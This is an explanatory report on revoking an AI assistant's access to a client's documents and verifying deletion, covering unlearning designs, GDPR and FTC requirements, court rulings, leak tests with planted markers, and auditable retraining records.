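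A separate expert for every source would be impractical if there were millions. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia so that they could switch off any one of about six million articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that every article uses and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article also uses 100 neurons from the pool, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title. A fact found in only one article tends to collect in that article's neurons from the pool, because few other articles change them. Facts found in many articles collect in the 500 shared neurons.

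Switching off an article's neurons had about the same effect as retraining without the article. The model lost facts that only that article contained and kept those it could learn or infer from other articles. In a second model, the researchers switched off the neurons for the Harry Potter books and then trained the model on part of their text. It relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, whereas ten training steps were enough to reverse ordinary unlearning.

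These tests left the switched-off weights in the model, so anyone who has the model and knows an article's title can work out which neurons to switch back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer could set those weights to zero, but articles share the same pool of neurons. Each deletion would disable one neuron in 80, so 80 deletions would disable about 63% of the pool. Developers also have to define the sources before training. The researchers leave data added by fine-tuning, such as the client folder, to future work.

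### Keeping facts in an outside database

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep facts out of the model's weights from the beginning. Their software marks facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and copies them into a database. The model sees the date during training but isn't penalised for failing to predict it, so training does little to make the model memorise it. The model learns to look the date up in the database instead. Deleting the entry should then be enough to make the model forget the date.

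Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested this with 12,228 deletions across 13 databases. With the database switched off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. With it on, the rate was 0.7% for the original database and 13.6% for databases with similar entries added. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for the seat of its government could still lead the model to Washington. The 13.6% understates the problem, because the model had answered only about 33% of those questions correctly before the deletions.

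The 0.11% may understate what remains in the weights, because a model trained to look up facts may answer badly without its database even when it has memorised some of them. With the database off, Zhao and colleagues' own model correctly completed 38.5% of factual statements, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model of the same size. Some of those answers may have been good guesses, but the researchers accept that some knowledge stays in the weights.

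*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the database entries with short passages of text, each linked to its source document. Those links would help the company find everything that came from document 212. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a model with 360 million weights.

| Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
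| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |

The store greatly improved accuracy, but the weights still held facts. Without its store, the model did almost as well on PopQA as the ordinary model. Both designs also require training a new model from scratch, and the researchers have built only small ones. Feldman and colleagues have not yet worked out how to update the store when someone fine-tunes the model.

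### Models that enforce permissions themselves

Other researchers put all the data in one set of weights and train the model to treat users differently. In *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, software subtly alters each question according to who is asking, and the model learns to reveal sensitive information only when the alteration indicates an authorised user. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to reason about permission before it answers. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* instead adjusts the model's internal representations as it runs, without any training.

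Saha and colleagues' method could make withdrawing access quick, because the software would only have to stop marking the assistant's questions as authorised. But the method only suppresses the data, and it depends on the model behaving correctly every time. Adapters are safer because ordinary software controls which ones are loaded, and no prompt can extract text from an adapter that isn't loaded.

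Jayaraman and colleagues measure leakage by access advantage, the difference between what a model provides with and without permission. One version uses membership inference, an attack that predicts whether a text was in the training data. The other compares how well the model performs its tasks. They tested three designs based on small trainable modules, using four public datasets.

A large difference in accuracy between authorised and unauthorised users does not prove that nothing leaks. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about a client correctly for authorised users and 30% for everyone else. If a model that never trained on the client's documents also scores 30%, there is no sign of a leak. If it scores only 5%, unauthorised users are learning a great deal from the documents. The company therefore also needs to test a model trained without the documents, as Ghosal and colleagues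 did by retraining without the data.

### Rebuilding the support model

The table compares the company's options, assuming 20 clients with 400 documents each.

| Design | Cost | Monday's withdrawal | If the client demands erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | One fine-tuning run | Bar the assistant from the whole model | Fine-tune again without the 400 documents |
| Documents only in the search index | A search and a longer prompt for each question | Change the assistant's permission | Delete the passages, embeddings and backups |
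| One full model per client | 20 models to store and run, with weaker answers | Leave one model out of the assistant's vote | Delete one model |
| One adapter per client | 20 short training runs, and no learning across clients | Stop loading one adapter for the assistant | Delete one adapter |
| One expert per client | A much larger model; FlexOlmo grew from 7 to 37 billion weights | Leave out one expert for the assistant | Delete the expert and repeat any router adjustment |
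| Outside fact store | Training a new model from scratch | Check permission at each lookup | Delete the entries and any similar ones |

The company should start with the search index. It can fine-tune the base model on its own manuals and on sample replies to invented clients. These teach the model to handle support questions without using anyone's confidential documents. The company should leave out old support chats, because they may quote documents from the folder.

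The company should then test the model on past questions from each client. If retrieval works well enough, that client needs no adapter. If the model keeps getting a client's technical language wrong, the company can train an adapter on that client's documents and record which ones it used. Adapters take up little storage. If each is 1% of the base model's size, 20 of them add 20% to the storage, while 20 full models would need 20 times the storage of one.

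Separate experts make little sense for a collection of 400 documents. At 5,000 tokens each, the documents total only two million tokens, whereas each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 50 billion.

The main drawback of separate adapters is that the model can't apply what it learned from one client's documents to another client's problem. But if an engineer finds a fix for a fault at one client, the company can write it up without the client's details and add it to the manuals, so the fix stays available to everyone after the client leaves.

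## Checking that a withdrawal has taken effect

By Monday afternoon the company has changed settings in half a dozen systems, and the client may ask whether the withdrawal worked. To answer, the company has to know what the withdrawal was required to achieve, then look for evidence that it did. For personal data, the law sets some of those requirements.

### What European law requires

The client folder almost certainly contains personal data, such as the names and email addresses of the client's staff. The main EU law on such data is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 7(3), people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, so if a company trained a model on Friday with someone's valid consent, the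 training remains lawful after that person withdraws consent on Monday.

Article 17 covers data the company still has. If the company relied on consent and has no other legal ground, it must erase the data "without undue delay". If it has published the data, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other organisations using the data that the person wants links and copies erased. The company may keep what it needs for legal claims or to meet an obligation under EU or national law.

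Monday's withdrawal does not trigger these duties by itself, because the company changed what its own assistant may read but nobody named in the folder withdrew consent. If one of the client's employees did, the company would have to erase that person's data or find another ground for keeping it, such as a law that requires it to keep invoices.

Neither article mentions trained models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed them in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. The GDPR stops applying to a model only if the model is anonymous, which means that the probability of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the probability of someone obtaining such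 data by asking it questions, even by accident, are both insignificant.

An output filter can reduce the second probability but may do nothing about the first. According to the EDPB, withstanding a set of known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. The authorities may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

A model built partly to give out personal data from its training does not meet this standard. For example, if the company fine-tuned the support model so that staff could ask it who handles the client's invoices, the EDPB would not consider the model anonymous.

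The company also has to keep records. The EDPB wants authorities to look for reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from the records that the company's measures worked, it may conclude that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the company did delete the data.

If a company used personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would be enough.

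### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required some companies to delete whole models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which settled the case in 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings made without express consent and any model developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information.

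Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each deletion. The order did not require a technical test of the models. Everalbum had to destroy them outright, so nobody had to work out how much of any photo remained in the weights. The order also let the FTC demand records, interview staff and pose as customers. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report after a year.

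Kohne, a lawyer at Akin Gump, describes a second such case, in which WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) paid $1.5 million and had to delete children's data and any algorithms derived from it.

The FTC may now order deletion less often. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador, who said that people view deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require anyone to delete data.

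Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted three million photos. The company later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. A useful certificate would list each model and its copies. Clarifai's assurance about sharing covered the photos, so it would need to say separately whether customers had downloaded any of the models.

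### Whether a model contains its training works

In November 2025, courts in Britain and Germany reached different conclusions about whether a model contains the works it trained on. Both cases concerned copyright, so the rulings don't settle what the GDPR or a client's contract requires. But if a model's weights can count in law as a copy of a document, deleting the original file still leaves a copy in the model.

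In the British case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The High Court disagreed. In the passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, the judge found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned during training.

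A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought over nine German songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court treated memorisation inside the model as reproduction, separate from any lyrics the chatbot later displayed. Germany's exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not memorisation. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, and it ordered OpenAI to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

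The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the German court considered particular texts that the model had reproduced, while the British judge considered Getty's pictures in general under a different statute. If the support model can reproduce document 212, the company would struggle to argue in Munich that the model does not contain it.

Both questions remain open. The German summary lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a term Getty argues does not require an actual copy. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026.

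### When the company has to keep evidence

A court may order a company to keep data that it would otherwise have to delete. In May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all the ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order included chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing any of their data.

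OpenAI objected, but a second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. In October, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve most new chats from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

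Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have seen it disappear from their account while OpenAI kept a copy. The GDPR's exceptions don't fit this situation well. The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so a company facing an American court order would have to rely on the exception for legal claims.

The company with the client folder could face a smaller version of this conflict, because document 305 is a letter about two disputed invoices. If the dispute may go to court, the company may have to keep the letter, the assistant's summary of it and the logs of what the assistant did. It can move them to an archive that only its lawyers can open, so that the assistant can't use them.

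The Everalbum order contains a sensible procedure for material that the law required the company to keep. Everalbum's sworn statement had to describe the material and name the legal duty. Within 30 days of that duty ending, Everalbum had to delete the material and swear a second statement. Without a similar deadline, a company could easily still have its archive after the dispute ends.

### A test for each place

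Each place that holds authority or data needs its own test.

| Place | Test | A pass shows | A pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Present the old access token and refresh token to every service that accepts them | Those services now refuse them | That the list of services is complete, or that nobody used the tokens earlier |
| Second agent | Have it request a document with the permission it received | It can no longer read the folder that way | That it kept no copies or passed nothing to a third agent |
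| Pending action | Trigger a harmless job that relies on the same permission | The service checks the permission when a job runs | That no other scheduler holds a similar job |
| Search index | Search as the assistant for exact sentences from the folder | The search service withholds those passages | That the passages have left the index or its backups |
| Agent memory | Question the assistant in a new session, then search the memory store directly | The tested questions and search terms find nothing | That no paraphrase or inference remains |
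| Support model | Call it as the assistant; after retraining, also probe it for the documents | The assistant can't reach it, or those probes recover nothing | That the weights hold nothing |

The folder service might reject the assistant's token at 09:05 because the service is down, not because access was withdrawn. The tester should therefore also make the request as an employee who still has access, and count the refusal as a pass only if the employee's request succeeds. The search test likewise needs sentences that an employee's search can find.

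Nobody should test the pending job by running the real export to see whether it fails. Sending a copy to a different server may not test the withdrawn permission, because the service may refuse the copy simply because its destination doesn't match the approval. It is better to set up a dummy job before the withdrawal, with one harmless document, a company server as the destination and an approval that depends on the assistant's permission. At 11:00 the log should show that the service refused the dummy job because the permission had been withdrawn.

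Testing an assistant's memory can put the withdrawn data back into it. If the tester asks, "Does the client's contract end on 30 June?", the assistant may save the date from the question. The tester should instead ask when the contract ends, turn off memory writing for the session and delete the transcript afterwards. The tester should also ask for parts of a fact and for answers in different formats, since agents in AfterDeleteBench could rebuild a code from separate pieces.

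Employees are still allowed to use the support model, so the check on Monday's withdrawal only needs to test whether the assistant can call it. Probing the model's weights makes sense if the client demands erasure and the company retrains the model.

### Planted markers and controls

If an assistant says a contract ends on 30 June, it may have remembered the date or guessed it. A planted marker removes most of this doubt. It is an invented detail that the model could not know from anywhere else, such as a random reference number in a dummy contract.

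The company has to plant markers before the AI system reads the folder. A marker added on Monday can test later searches and exports, but it can't show what the assistant remembered from the week before. Using different markers in different copies also helps trace a leak. If the copy for the search index contains one number and the copy for fine-tuning contains another, the number that appears in an answer indicates which copy it came from.

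For a model, the company can do more than wait for the number to appear. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured how strongly a model preferred a planted code to similar codes that it had never seen. Suppose the company generates 1,024 random codes, plants one and locks the rest away. It then ranks all 1,024 by the probability that the model gives each one:

```
exposure = log2(number of codes) − log2(rank of the planted code)
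```

If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 10 − 0 = 10. A model that had never seen the code would rank it first by chance only once in 1,024 times. After retraining, the code should be equally likely to land anywhere in the list. A rank of 3 would be suspicious, because chance would put the code in the top three only 0.3% of the time. This method can detect a trace of the code even if the model would never write it in an answer. A single planted code gives an erratic result, so the company should plant perhaps 20.

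The people carrying out the deletion should not know the markers, because they could delete only those and leave the rest of the data. Even then, markers make deletion look easier than it is, because a real fact can survive as a paraphrase after the original wording is deleted.

For real facts, the company needs a never-exposed control, a system that has never had access to the folder but uses the same model, instructions and other documents. If the assistant gives the right date in 40 of 100 tests after the deletion and the control gives it in 38, the assistant is probably guessing from the contracts of similar clients. A much lower score for the control would suggest a leak, but any other difference between the two systems could also explain the gap.

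### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the company asks 100 questions and recovers nothing. The true recovery rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 100 clean results is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^100 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295
```

If 100 test questions after a withdrawal produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 1,000 similar questions from employees each month would produce about 30 leaks. When a test finds no leaks, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper 95% confidence limit for the leak rate.

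| Trials with no recovery | Highest rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single recovery among 100 trials raises the limit to about 4.7%. More importantly, it settles whether the information is still there.

The trials are often less independent than they look. If the tester asks about each of ten documents in ten different wordings, the ten questions about one document may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the company has only ten independent trials, and the limit rises to 26%. Asking a model the same question 100 times at settings that always produce the same answer amounts to one trial.

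The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones. Someone trying to extract a contract will choose the questions most likely to work, so a 3% limit for ordinary questions is a poor guide to that person's chances. The company should test both ordinary questions and deliberate attacks and report a figure for each.

Sampling is unnecessary where software can check every item. If the company checks the permission labels of 100 randomly chosen documents out of the 400 and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that no more than ten of the 400 have the wrong label. A script can check all 400 labels in a few seconds, which leaves no sampling error.

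### Why the weights alone can't prove unlearning

Suppose the client demands erasure, and the company says it has retrained the support model without the 400 documents. The client's auditor receives the new weights but can't confirm the claim from them, even with unlimited time, because different training data can lead to the same weights.

In a typical training step, the software averages the weight changes calculated from a small batch of examples. If Document 212 would raise a particular weight by 0.3 and an email would raise it by 0.1, a batch of the two raises it by 0.2. A batch of two product manuals that would each raise it by 0.2 has the same effect. Someone who sees only the weight before and after the step can't tell which batch the company used.

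Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) extended this argument to whole training runs in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. For small image classifiers, they found substitute batches that left out a chosen example but reproduced each training step almost exactly. A dishonest company could therefore keep its old model and produce a training log that omits the example it was asked to delete. They concluded that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure a company follows, and that an auditor can check only whether the company followed it.

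In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions under which no other batch of data could produce exactly the same training step, and every saved model they examined met them. Substitute batches that almost reproduced a step introduced small errors, which grew into visible differences later in training. A training log is therefore much harder to fake if the auditor requires an exact match. But honest replays can also differ slightly, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so the company has to set up its training to be exactly repeatable.

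Useful training records include:

- a cryptographic fingerprint of every document and of the starting weights
- the order of the batches, the random seeds and the software versions
- weights saved at regular intervals
- a fingerprint of the final weights

The auditor can pick random intervals between saved sets of weights, repeat the training for those intervals and compare the results with the saved weights. For a model fine-tuned on a few thousand documents, it may be practical to repeat the whole run. The auditor can then check that the weights running on the server have the same fingerprint as the retrained model.

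The company should deposit the fingerprints with an outside party during training, so that it can't adjust them later to suit a withdrawal. Even perfect records cover only the run that the company chose to disclose. They can't show that nobody kept the old weights on a laptop, so the sworn statement in the Everalbum order is still useful.

### The timetable for Monday's withdrawal

The timetable below follows the withdrawal from 09:00 to the last copy the company has to account for. "Stopped" means a permission or job no longer works. "Deleted" means the company removed a copy, and "suppressed" means the copy still exists but the assistant can't use it. "Unresolved" means the company can't yet confirm the result.

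It assumes that the assistant received its token just before 09:00, that the second agent has no other source of permission, and that the company has chosen to keep archived summaries for 90 days. The folder and its passages in the index stay in place for employees.

| When | What happens | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The company removes the assistant from the folder's ACL and cancels its access and refresh tokens. Services that check every use refuse its next request. | Stopped |
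| 09:00 | Services that check only a token's signature and expiry still accept the access token. | Unresolved until 10:00 |
| 09:01 | The company cancels the permission that the assistant passed to the second agent. | Stopped |
| 09:03 | An administrator deletes the 11:00 export from the scheduler. | Stopped |
| 09:06 | The search service starts refusing the assistant any passage from the folder. | Suppressed |
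| 09:07 | The company ends the assistant's open conversations and blocks its access to old transcripts. | Suppressed |
| 09:08 | A full refresh of the index's permissions begins. | Unresolved until every label has changed |
| 09:10 | The company removes stored answers that drew on the folder. | Deleted |
| 09:12 | The support model starts refusing calls from the assistant and its tools. | Suppressed |
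| 09:20 | A filter hides the affected memory summaries, which move to a restricted archive. | Suppressed |
| 10:00 | The access token expires. A tester replays it at every service. | Stopped |
| 11:00 | The dummy job fails for the right reason, and the log shows no export to the auditor. | Stopped |
| Tuesday 08:00 | The next scheduled refresh corrects any labels that Monday's refresh missed. A script checks all 400 documents, and the search block stays on. | Suppressed |
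| The provider's time limit | The model provider's cached prompts expire. | Unresolved until the provider confirms it |
| Day 90 | The company deletes the archived summaries, apart from any that the invoice dispute requires it to keep. | Deleted |
| End of the dispute | The company's lawyers release the remaining summaries, and the company deletes them within 30 days. | Suppressed until then |
| End of the backup schedule | The last backup containing the summaries expires. | Suppressed until then |
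| No fixed date | The second agent's own notes, and any copy of the support model that a contractor downloaded, depend on other people's cooperation. | Unresolved |

The assistant could still search the folder for six minutes after the withdrawal and read its own summaries for twenty. The company should check the logs for that time, because an answer the assistant sent at 09:15 would be another copy to trace. Each unresolved entry needs a named employee and a date for the next check.

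Suppressed data can also become available again. If the company restores Sunday's backup after a fault, the old summaries and permission labels will return with it. The company should keep a list of withdrawals outside the systems it backs up, and apply that list to any restored system before the assistant reconnects.
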